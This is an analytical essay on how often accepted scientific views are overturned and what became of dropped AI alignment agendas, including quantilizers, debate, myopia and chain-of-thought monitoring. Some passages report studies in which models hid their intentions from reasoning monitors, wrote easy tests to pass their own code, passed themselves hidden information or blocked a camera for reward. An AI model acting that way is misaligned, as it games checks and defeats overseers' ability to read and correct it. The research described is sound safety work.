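### Mizrahi's random samples

Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, replaced the hand-picked list with a random sample. He searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", collected 124 instances, and used a random number generator to pick 40 of them. He then sorted the 40 by their current standing:

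| Current standing | Theories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 29 | 72.5% |
| Abandoned | 6 | 15% |
| Debated | 5 | 12.5% |

Taken at face value, this sample limits vindication to 15%, or to 27.5% if all the debated theories are eventually overturned. With only forty theories, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 6% to 30% for the lower figure and from about 15% to 44% for the higher one. But even 44% is about half of Laudan's 86%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

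Mizrahi's choice of books might have skewed his sample. Three of the four were current dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and only *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science* was a work of history. Ruhmkorff suspects that reference works of this kind cover current theories more fully than past ones. A philosopher's blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), raises the same concern and suggests checking whether the percentages would change if the sample came from the historical work alone. Mizrahi's sample has its own survivorship bias, because a theory that scientists dropped and forgot had little chance of getting into a modern dictionary.

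Mizrahi tried again in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2017). This time he searched the physics and chemistry dictionaries and the historical companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something that a theory assumes to exist). He drew 40 of the 1,046 entries and judged 32 to be accepted, 3 abandoned and 5 debated. He notes that the dictionaries include phlogiston and caloric, but this is only mildly reassuring because the most famous failures are the most likely to get an entry.

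Some of the sorting is also doubtful. Mizrahi listed jumping genes, stretches of DNA that can move around the genome, as debated, although biologists have accepted them for decades and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. The accepted items include ions, ion pairs, radical ions, counterions and the ion atmosphere. Chemists could hardly give up ions and keep the other four, so these five entries are not independent tests of how well theories last.

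In the same paper, Mizrahi searched journal articles published since the early 1980s for the word "posit" and its variants. Fifty random results in the life sciences yielded 32 things that scientists currently believe in or discuss, and 50 in physics yielded 42. He compared these totals with the 12 items he counts on Laudan's list. But Laudan could have made his list any length, so the comparison does not show how often theories fail. Recent articles are also bound to be mostly about current ideas. Mizrahi counted the multiverse as a current posit, though he had classed it as debated in his sample from the reference works.

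Ruhmkorff describes a better method, in which historians would report which theories scientists in a given field accepted at a given date, how widely and for how long, and when, if ever, they came to regard each one as refuted. Theories that scientists still accept would count only for the years they have lasted so far. This would be like following rejected manuscripts from the day a journal turned them down.

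### When 95% of scientists agree

An average for all accepted theories hides large differences in how firmly scientists hold them. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers considers a claim safe from being overturned if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He argues that scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard, despite enormous opportunity to do so. One of his examples of such a claim is that smoking causes cancer.

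Vickers words claims such as "smoking causes cancer" carefully. Researchers may still revise their account of how smoking causes cancer, and an outsider could be right about those details. But if Vickers is correct, an outsider who denies that smoking causes cancer at all has almost no chance of being right.

Most geologists once rejected continental drift, so it looks like a counterexample. Vickers devotes a chapter of *Identifying Future-Proof Science* to the case and, according to Branch's (2024) review of the book, concludes that the belief in fixed continents met neither part of the standard. The history supports his conclusion, since drift had supporters among prominent geologists and a warmer reception in Europe than in America. But this is a judgement from the surviving record, because nobody has a poll of the world's geologists from 1930 that could show whether 80% or 96% of them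 would have called fixed continents a fact.

Vickers's rule of thumb for such cases is to look for debate at the conferences and in the journals where the experts meet. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, replies that laypeople may not know which conferences matter, and that journals are a less reliable guide to scientific quality than Vickers assumes. Hindsight also makes the rule harder to apply to the past. Once a view has been overturned, historians have a reason to look for early doubters, and they usually find some. They have less reason to look for forgotten critics of a view that survived. Overturned views may therefore seem to have had less support than they did, which would make Vickers's record look better than it is.

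Nineteenth-century physics is a harder case for Vickers because physicists then agreed on much that relativity and quantum mechanics later overturned. He excludes it because the community was not diverse. About 99% of its members were men, most of them wealthy and from a few Western countries. Branch objects that Vickers requires a diversity of perspectives but never defines it, and that he would need to show that a mostly male community lacked it. Mößner finds it odd that, on this view, scientists might have been unable to agree on any facts before universities admitted women.

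In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies that his standard is sufficient but not necessary, so a claim can be a fact without meeting it. This answers Mößner's point and lets Vickers make the standard as strict as he likes, but Branch points out that a stricter standard is less interesting. Vickers adds that a more diverse group of physicists might have been more cautious, and cites research on overconfidence in men. One of the studies is about people buying shares, which is weak evidence about how physicists judge theories.

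Another critic, David Harker, suggests that a diverse community of geologists could easily have agreed that continents do not move. Vickers answers that nothing like this has happened. But scientific communities as large and diverse as Vickers requires are mostly recent, so there has been little time to see whether the facts they agree on will be overturned.

The number of claims that have met the standard also matters, because even when none of a random sample has failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size (with 95% confidence). That is up to about 10% for 30 claims and 1% for 300. Vickers's book lists 30 established facts, but he chose them as good examples, so, like Laudan's failures, they are not a random sample. He is trying to set up an institute to survey scientists on particular claims, which would let later researchers test his standard on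 claims recorded in advance.

### Reversals in medicine

Doctors have had to give up standard treatments far more often than Vickers's record would suggest. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of those 2,044 articles, 363 tested a practice that was already standard, and 146 of the 363 (40%) contradicted it, according to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, a later review from the same group. The other 217 either supported the practice or were inconclusive.

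A follow-up, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. It found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, so they could not reverse an established practice. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share was 24%. Systematic reviews, which combine the results of several studies, confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. The rest had an inconclusive review or none. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share to about 13% of the trials of established practices.

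None of these figures measures the share of all medical practices that do not work, because researchers are more likely to run a trial when they already doubt a treatment, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Doctors had also adopted many practices without strong evidence. In cardiology, only 11% of the recommendations in the main American guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence. The follow-up counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or even a few doctors used it outside trials. Many of the reversed practices therefore probably never had close to 95% agreement, so they do not refute Vickers.

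A reversal also rarely proves that an outsider's own treatment works. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer. It withdrew the approval in 2011, after further research found that the drug did not help patients live longer. People who had doubted the drug were right, but its failure was not evidence that a rival treatment worked.

Ruhmkorff uses medicine to argue for pessimism one field at a time. The evidence comes from John Ioannidis, who in 2005 checked clinical studies that other researchers had cited more than 1,000 times. Of those that later researchers had re-tested, 41% had been contradicted or had reported an effect at least twice as large as the later one. For example, a 1993 study suggested that vitamin E reduces heart disease, but a more powerful study in 2000 found no effect. Ruhmkorff counts an effect that shrank by half as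 refuted, which is too harsh for the present purpose, because a sceptic who said the treatment did nothing would still be wrong. About 21% of the re-tested studies were contradicted outright.

These studies are a better basis for prediction than Laudan's list. They used similar methods over little more than a decade, so the failures of some are a reasonable guide to how the next study of the same kind will fare. Ruhmkorff does not extend this pessimism to the germ theory of disease, or even to medical questions that several large trials have since examined. He also does not think that many such local results would justify distrusting science as a whole.

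### A limit for each kind of consensus

The limit on vindication therefore depends on what the outsider opposes:

| Accepted view | Share that failed | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A single, highly cited clinical study | 21% contradicted | Covers only studies that others re-tested |
| An established medical practice | 24% to 40% | Researchers chose which practices to test |
| A theory in a reference work | 15% | The books favour theories that survived |
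| A claim that 95% of a large, diverse community calls a fact | None known | Nobody has counted the claims that qualify |

Someone who doubts a treatment that rests on one famous trial could easily be right, but a new theory of matter has to overcome much better evidence and also be right about what replaces the old theory. Disputes like the one over ulcers in 1984 fall in between. Most specialists then blamed acid, but no trial had yet tested whether antibiotics would keep the ulcers from coming back.

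Outsiders may also pick their targets well. If they mostly attack the weakest accepted views, which are overturned more often than average, the limit for outsiders will be higher than the average suggests. It will be lower if they mostly choose theories for their fame. The right reference class is therefore accepted views with about as much evidence and agreement behind them as the one in dispute, so a 40% failure rate for medical practices does not support denying that germs cause disease.

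## What became of dropped alignment agendas

Alignment research is a young field with few accepted theories for an outsider to overturn, so the failure rates of established theories are a poor guide to it. Its own dropped ideas would be a better reference class, but researchers seldom announce when they drop one.

The closest thing to a census of alignment agendas is a yearly list of who is working on what. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, appeared in November 2023. Its compilers complained that the field had almost no shared record of which ideas people had abandoned or renamed, or why. They followed it with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

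### How the census works

The 2025 edition sorts research into about 70 agendas, most of which span several papers and organisations. The compilers grouped work that shared similar methods, aims or the same circle of researchers. They admit that the resulting agendas are very different kinds of things. One is a tightly organised project at Anthropic, while another covers hundreds of people across the industry who adjust models after seeing what they produce, without a leader or common plan.

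According to the project's *Methodology* page, the compilers looked for papers and posts from the year ending 30 November 2025. They moved agendas with no public output in that time to the bottom of the list, and put those they knew were inactive in a section called the Graveyard. In most cases they first asked the people involved whether they had missed anything.

The 2025 Graveyard is very short. It lists half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, including its work on JEPA, a design for systems that learn by predicting an abstract summary of what they will observe. It also lists the "science of evals", an effort to make tests of AI models more rigorous. Neither idea has clearly been abandoned. Yann LeCun, JEPA's best-known advocate, left Meta to continue this line of work at his own company, and the compilers noted newer work beside the entry on evals.

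The census is also rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. After publication, someone from AE Studio pointed out that three papers in the company's entry were listed under made-up titles, apparently written by a language model, although the links led to real work.

More seriously, the census has its own survivorship bias. The 2023 edition listed only agendas that its main author had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. The Graveyards contain only ideas that somebody remembered, much as Mizrahi's dictionaries left out theories that scientists had forgotten. A proposal that appeared in one blog post and got no replies probably won't be in any edition.

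### Following the 2023 Graveyard forward

The 2023 review has a much longer Graveyard, with seventeen entries. For eleven of them, the compilers named a successor, a related agenda or someone still working on something similar. They wrote, for example, that impact measures had become "power aversion" and that oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, was more absorbed into work on language models than dead.

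Nobody has traced these entries systematically, but the descriptions in the 2025 review allow a rough match:

| What the 2025 review contains | Entries in the 2023 Graveyard | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A heading with the same name | Debate | 1 |
| A heading for a close relative | Provably beneficial AI, quantilizers, oracle AI, tool AI, aligning narrowly superhuman models, automated interpretation of networks | 6 |
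| No clear match | Ambitious value learning, HCH, iterated amplification, market making, logical inductors, impact measures, robots that communicate their objectives | 7 |
| Not applicable, because the entry was one group's project | Projects at MIRI, Redwood Research and EleutherAI | 3 |

Some dropped agendas closely match later ones. In 2023 the compilers listed the automated interpretation of networks as dropped, defining it as having software propose explanations of what parts of a network do. In 2025 they listed five outputs under "AI explanations of AIs", which includes automatic descriptions of what makes a neuron respond. Oracle AI and tool AI more loosely resemble "Scientist AI", a proposal, with two outputs, for systems that model the world but do not act in it.

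A renamed idea can also disappear again. HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The 2023 compilers pointed readers to a successor called QACI, which had its own entry in 2023 and 2024 but no heading in 2025.

This table cannot show how often dropped agendas were revived. The compilers redraw their categories every year, so an idea without a heading may have been merged into another agenda, and they warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about its relevance. They also did not record when work on each idea stopped, so readers cannot tell a revival from work that never stopped. For example, the 2023 compilers put debate in the Graveyard, saying that it now went by other names, but they also listed a new paper on debate among Google DeepMind's outputs for that year.

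The share of ideas that revived, excluding the three group projects, depends on what counts as a revival. It is 1 in 14 (7%) if only debate counts, 7 in 14 (50%) if close relatives of the dropped ideas also count, and possibly zero if debate never stopped. Two years is also a short follow-up time.

"Externalised reasoning oversight", an agenda at Anthropic, is the clearest revival in the three editions, although the compilers never put it in a Graveyard. Its researchers wanted a model to write out its reasoning in English so that people could read it and catch dangerous plans. The compilers listed it as active in 2023, but in the 2024 review it was one of two agendas with no public output that year. By 2025 they had a new heading for much the same idea, "chain of thought monitoring", which listed 17 outputs from several organisations.

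In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and other companies followed, so a great deal of written reasoning suddenly became available to read. The old recipe for graphite oxide similarly became useful once physicists began to study graphene.

Anthropic's researchers had also suggested penalising a model in training when its reasoning looked dangerous, and this part of the original proposal fared badly. In a 2025 paper that Arb Research lists, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised in this way could learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. Researchers have revived the idea of reading a model's reasoning, but they now have good evidence against penalising the model for it.

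The 2024 Graveyard mostly records closed or relocated teams, not dropped ideas. It includes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed that year, and David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which the same review lists as active at the Mila institute in Montreal. It also includes the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the whole team, not just dropped its name. One of the compilers replied that other people were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

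### A second list and the objections to it

Alignment researchers drew up another list in an online discussion of ideas that the field had more or less abandoned. The person who started it meant only that work had stopped, not that it was right to stop. Six ideas opened the list:

- **Impact measures.** Developers would penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.
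- **Quantilizers.** A system would choose at random from the better actions a trusted person might take, instead of searching for the best possible action.
- **Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).** A person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, so the system has to learn it from what the person does.
- **Market making.** One model predicts what a person will eventually believe about a question, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training continues until no argument changes it.
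- **STEM AI.** Developers would train a system on science and engineering but keep it from learning about people, so that it could not easily manipulate them.
- **Microscope AI.** People would train a network, never let it act, and study its insides to learn what it had discovered.

Other participants disputed several of these. One thought market making was no more abandoned than debate or iterated amplification, because nobody had found any of the three easy to make work. That is a fair point about the state of the research, but the person who listed market making acknowledged that it had only ever been one post.

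Another participant expected researchers to return to microscope AI and STEM AI when the next training run looked dangerous and nobody knew how to control the result. This forecast does not show that anyone is working on either idea now. A different defence of microscope AI was that language models already turn what they have learned into code and formal proofs that people can inspect. But this is a very loose version of the idea, since the models produce the code themselves and nobody has to look inside the models.

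CIRL had a more candid defender, who thought it was basically the right idea but agreed that the field had largely abandoned it. The defender blamed this on the difficulty of making CIRL work when the designers' assumptions about people are wrong. However, the 2025 review still lists five outputs under "assistance games", the broader name for CIRL and its relatives.

### Have quantilizers come back under another name?

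The most interesting dispute concerned quantilizers. One participant argued that AI companies had been using something very like them for years without meaning to.

Quantilizers are a response to a problem with maximising. Suppose a system scores possible actions by how well they seem to achieve a goal, but the scoring is slightly wrong. If the system searches widely enough for the highest score, it may find an action that scores highly only because of the mistake, and that action could be disastrous.

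A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as how often a careful person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1), and picks one at random, weighted by how often that person would take it.

This gives a simple guarantee. Discarding nine-tenths of the distribution can make each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, so:

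expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted distribution ÷ q

If the trusted person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top tenth. A maximiser, by contrast, could choose a disastrous action every time. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful.

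A smaller q gives better-scoring actions but a weaker limit on harm, and a quantilizer can't take an action the trusted person would never take, even a good one. The limit on harm also weakens over a series of choices. If a system quantilizes each of three successive choices separately at q = 0.1, some sequences could become 1,000 times as likely as they would be if the trusted person were choosing.

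The modern relative of this method is a penalty that developers often use when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. They begin with a model that already writes sensibly and subtract points as the new model drifts away from it. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

drift = average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

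The average is over the new model's answers. Like a quantilizer, the method starts from a reasonable distribution and improves on it without straying too far. The participant who made this comparison said that developers adopted the penalty mainly because a model trained without it began to produce nonsense, and not for safety.

The penalty resembles a quantilizer but lacks the most important part of its guarantee. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become, whereas the penalty applies to an average, which may hardly change when one rare answer becomes much more likely.

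Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a drift of ln 10, or about 2.3, and gives that answer at most once in 100,000 attempts. Another model with the same drift could give it about 20% of the time if the relative frequencies of all the other answers stayed the same.

The guarantee has other gaps. The penalty discourages drift but doesn't cap it, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for almost any drift. Developers may also train a model in stages and measure the drift at each stage from the previous version, which lets small changes add up. The original model also learned from a huge amount of text, some of it harmful, so it is not the trusted distribution that the guarantee assumes.

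The success of the KL penalty shows that staying close to a sensible starting point is useful in practice, but it does not support the central claim about quantilizers, which is that they limit expected harm. Direct work on the idea continues on a small scale. The 2023 compilers put quantilizers in the Graveyard but listed "mild optimisation", the broader aim of building systems that do not push a goal to extremes, as an active agenda with perhaps two full-time researchers. The 2025 edition lists four outputs for that agenda.

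### Debate and myopia

Debate can more plausibly be called a revived agenda. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone picks the winner. Its proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that training the systems to win also trains them to be honest.

The main obstacle has been what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater divides a claim into a great many smaller ones, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may be sure that something is wrong but unable to find the false step without an impossible amount of work, so the judge has no reason to prefer the honest side.

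In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how probable each one is but does not have to find the false one. The prover can then challenge those estimates, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims. The three researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest opponent.

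The most important assumption is that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the estimated probabilities. Some difficult arguments may not meet this assumption. The result is also mathematical, so it does not establish whether real models trained this way would become honest or whether human judges would follow the rules well enough. Experiments have tested simpler kinds of debate. A study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, which Arb Research lists among 2025 outputs, found that debate between AI systems helped people assess controversial claims.

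Debate also shows how much an idea can depend on one person. Irving helped propose it in 2018, worked on it at Google DeepMind, and later joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, where colleagues have built on it. If he had moved to another subject, the compilers might have had much less work on debate to list in 2025.

Myopia is the idea that a system should optimize only for the immediate result of each action. Such a system has no incentive to prepare a trick that would only work later. The drawback is that it also has no incentive to plan ahead when planning would be useful.

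In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a way round this drawback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets credit for an early step if it leads to a reward later. With MONA, the credit for each step depends only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later.

In one of their coding experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests so that its program would pass. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests on their merits, and making them easy brought no benefit. The team found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a model handling loan applications could pass itself hidden information about the applicant. In the other, a simulated robot could block a camera to collect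 extra reward.

MONA prevented these tricks without the overseers having to recognise them. But it protects only against cheating that takes several steps, so a model could still cheat within one. It also depends on how well the overseer can tell which steps are useful. The three tasks were small compared with the jobs that AI agents now do.

Some developers may have been using a weak kind of myopia by accident. In the online discussion about abandoned ideas, one participant pointed out that training often ends when a chatbot finishes its reply, so the model gets no reward for influencing what the user does next. The participant was unsure whether training still worked this way. This kind of myopia offers less protection when an agent works for hours on one task, because a reward at the end can still encourage a trick near the beginning.

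### Three recent retreats

Well-known groups have also turned away from work that they had once made a priority, and they explained why.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, concluded in 2020 that a research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress before someone built AI systems smarter than people. In a poll of most of its researchers a few months earlier, the median forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years. The leaders had also found politicians and the public more receptive than expected, and now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

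One dissenter at MIRI thought research was still what the institute did best and would help persuade government advisers. MIRI kept some research going, but by the end of 2024 the compilers had put its agent foundations team in the Graveyard, noting that some members were continuing elsewhere. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means to have and pursue goals, and the 2025 review lists it as an active agenda with ten outputs.

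Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. These tools break down a network's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. In March 2025 the team reported testing whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. A much simpler method, which looks for a single direction in the network's activity, worked better. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among others.

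The rest of the field did not follow at once. For the year that includes this report, the compilers counted 44 outputs on sparse coding, the agenda that covers these tools. Only the agenda for attacking models to find their weaknesses had more, with 57. Some of the sparse coding papers were probably under way before the negative result appeared, so the count of 44 doesn't show how many researchers disagreed with that result.

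Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explained that the team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team had found complete explanations difficult to achieve. It was having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already used such tools to monitor its models, though the team did not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

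The reasons for dropping these agendas differ in how much they count against the ideas. DeepMind's team saw its method lose in a direct comparison. Anthropic's team had worked for years toward a goal that was proving slow to reach, which is weaker evidence that the goal is impossible. MIRI's decision depended heavily on how much time its leaders thought was left. Someone who expects human-level AI much later could accept all their technical judgements and still want the research to continue.

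### Refuted, resisted or neglected?

Most of these ideas fit only loosely into the three kinds of rejection, but the closest fit for each is:

| Idea | Closest kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Refuted for one use | A simpler method detected harmful requests better |
| Debate | Resisted | Obfuscated arguments seemed to let a dishonest debater win |
| CIRL | Resisted | Critics doubt it would work with wrong assumptions about people |
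| Complete explanation of networks | Resisted | Anthropic's team found it too difficult to keep as its main goal |
| MIRI's earlier research | Resisted | Its own leaders lost hope in it without a decisive test |
| Quantilizers | Neglected | Few people work on them, though the guarantee still holds |
| Impact measures | Neglected | No clear successor in the 2025 review |
| Market making | Neglected | A single post |
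| STEM AI and microscope AI | Neglected | Few or no direct attempts to build either |
| Myopia | Neglected | Some training is partly myopic by accident, but few groups have studied it |

Sparse autoencoders are the only case in which a direct test went against the idea, and that test covered a single use. In this respect, dropped alignment ideas are more like John Lykoudis's antibiotic pill, which never got a proper trial, than like N-rays. Lykoudis was an exception, though, so the comparison does not mean that many of these ideas are right.

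None of the revivals has been vindicated yet either. The central claim about debate is that it would keep AI systems honest on questions too hard for people to judge. To test that directly, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges do not, and success on those questions may not carry over to ones that nobody can answer. Robert Wood could expose N-rays by removing a prism, but for many alignment ideas nobody has yet designed such a decisive test.

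## What low revival rates imply for dropped agendas

Supporters of a dropped alignment agenda can cite neural networks as a famous precedent in their own field. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most leading AI researchers thought this approach was a dead end.

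### The return of neural networks

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a 400-pixel camera fed a single layer of 512 connections, or weights, which training strengthened or weakened. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with only one such layer cannot learn some very simple patterns, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. They also judged, without proof, that adding layers would lead nowhere.

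Many researchers treated the judgement as part of the proof. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* quotes a 1983 textbook in which Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt had succeeded. Olazaran, who studied the controversy, argues that the official story, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from the rise of a rival approach. Its supporters programmed computers with symbols and logic, and they had gained funding and authority. Researchers rewrote that story after neural networks revived in the late 1980s, but the new version had its own distortions. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert complained that it resembled a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he was a character.

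Neural networks survived because people outside mainstream AI kept working on them. Engineers studied them for pattern recognition, and psychologists used them to model the brain. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed how to train networks with several layers using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines were using its technology.

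Backpropagation needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had, so neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise the contents of photographs. It ran on graphics chips, which cheaply do many calculations at once, and it easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years.

The success of larger neural networks vindicated the approach 43 years after Minsky and Papert's book. But their proof about single-layer networks still holds, and nobody had shown that the larger networks couldn't work. The approach had also kept some researchers, funding and at least one commercial use throughout its last period of low support, while an alignment idea that nobody is working on has none of these.

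### The methods that did not come back

Expert systems were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules for a computer to apply. The computer maker DEC used one, XCON, to configure customers' orders, and said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few companies could afford that.

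Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse. Most of the losses happened because users had not accepted the systems, developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because the systems performed poorly or saved too little. The systems were catalogued before their outcomes were known, so they form a proper cohort, and their history shows that organisations often drop systems that work. The kind of rules used in expert systems also survived under other names, such as "business logic", but expert systems never regained the lead in AI.

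Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build computers that reasoned by logical inference, using many processors at once, but logical inference did not become the basis of later AI. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 *New York Times* article, lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as a benefit of the project.

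The longest attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the early 1980s. His team wrote down common sense one statement at a time, expecting that the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc reached about 30 million statements after 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but the breakthrough never came. Communications of the ACM puts the cost at more than $500 million. But in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with many new ideas, including ways to reason at scale and to represent context. Lenat later proposed combining a system like Cyc with language models, so some form of it could still return.

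The winning approach was hard to pick in advance. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named symbols, neural networks, and artificial life as the three main approaches to AI. Artificial life included robots that learn by interacting with their surroundings and programs that improve by a kind of evolution, but it soon faded as a unified field. Adding it to the list makes five approaches, one of which now leads AI. That 20% rate has the same defect as Laudan's list of failed theories, because these five are the approaches that historians remember best.

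### Which past cases resemble a dropped agenda?

The estimate for a dropped agenda depends heavily on the reference class:

| Past cases | Share that came back | What counted as coming back |
|---|---|---|
| Famous refuted claims | 0 of 4 | Experts accepted the central claim |
| Neglected physics papers | 1 in 600 | Five citations a year for two years |
| Shelved drugs | 1 in 16 | A large trial for a new use |
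| Well-known AI approaches | 1 in 5 | Leading the field |

A dropped idea should be compared with refuted claims only if it failed a direct test, and only for the use that the test covered. Few dropped alignment ideas have been tested directly.

The revival rate for neglected papers seems a better guide to ideas such as quantilizers, which few people ever took up. The physics papers in the table had averaged at most one citation a year for five years. But an agenda usually includes several papers, any of which might revive. If an agenda had ten papers, each with an independent 1 in 600 chance of reviving, the chance that at least one would revive is about 1.7%. The true figure is probably lower, because papers on the same idea tend to be revived or ignored together. Even if one did revive, a few more citations would not show that the idea was right.

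Shelved drugs resemble dropped agendas in that an organisation decided to stop them, often for both scientific and practical reasons. However, the drugs in that programme had already been selected as promising, and nobody has screened most dropped agendas in this way. Old AI methods are closest in subject matter, and their prospects also depended on computing power, but there are too few of them to give a useful rate.

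A reasonable starting guess seems to be that a dropped agenda with nothing special in its favour has about a 1% chance of revival. This is a judgement, since no study has measured the rate. The guess should rise to several percent if the obstacle that stopped the work is gone, and fall close to zero if the idea has clearly failed at what its supporters still want to use it for.

We can't yet use the record of alignment research to correct this guess. The 2023 Graveyard held 14 ideas, not counting the projects of single groups, and none has been clearly vindicated. Even if each had a 5% chance of being vindicated by now, there would be a 49% chance that none had been. These verdicts could also change. A historian judging AI methods in 1983, fourteen years after Minsky and Papert's book, would have called neural networks a failure and expert systems a success.

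### Belief and investment

Suppose an ordinary research project costs one unit and produces results worth one unit. Reviving a dropped agenda would also cost one unit, but its results would be worth 50 if the idea is right. If the idea has a 1% chance of being right, the expected value is half a unit, which is too little to justify the revival.

Now suppose that a small re-test costs a tenth of a unit and reliably shows whether the idea works. In 99 cases out of 100, the funder loses only the cost of the test. In the other case, the funder gains 49 units after paying for the full programme, not counting the test. The expected gain after subtracting the cost of the test is 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39 units, so the test is worth funding even if the funder is 99% sure that the idea is wrong.

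The reference class now makes a practical difference:

| Chance that the idea is right | Net value of a full programme | Net value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 | −0.92 | −0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | −0.50 | +0.39 |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1 | +3.0 |

If dropped agendas are revived at the same rate as neglected papers, even the cheap test is not quite worth its cost. At the higher rate for shelved drugs, the full programme would be worth funding without a test, though testing first would still be better.

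Real tests also make mistakes. If the re-test catches 80% of right ideas and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, the net value at a 1% chance falls from 0.39 to 0.19. If it passes 30% of bad ideas instead, the value falls to about zero, because the funder pays for more full programmes that fail. The assumed payoff matters just as much. If success were worth 5 units instead of 50, even a perfect test would lose money. Supporters of an idea usually supply the estimate of its payoff, so a funder should check that number especially carefully.

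### Why a community might back a long shot

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined a community that can work on a problem by more than one method, where each extra researcher on a method adds less than the one before. If everyone joins the most promising method, the last few researchers add very little, so the community may have a better chance of solving the problem if those researchers try a less promising one.

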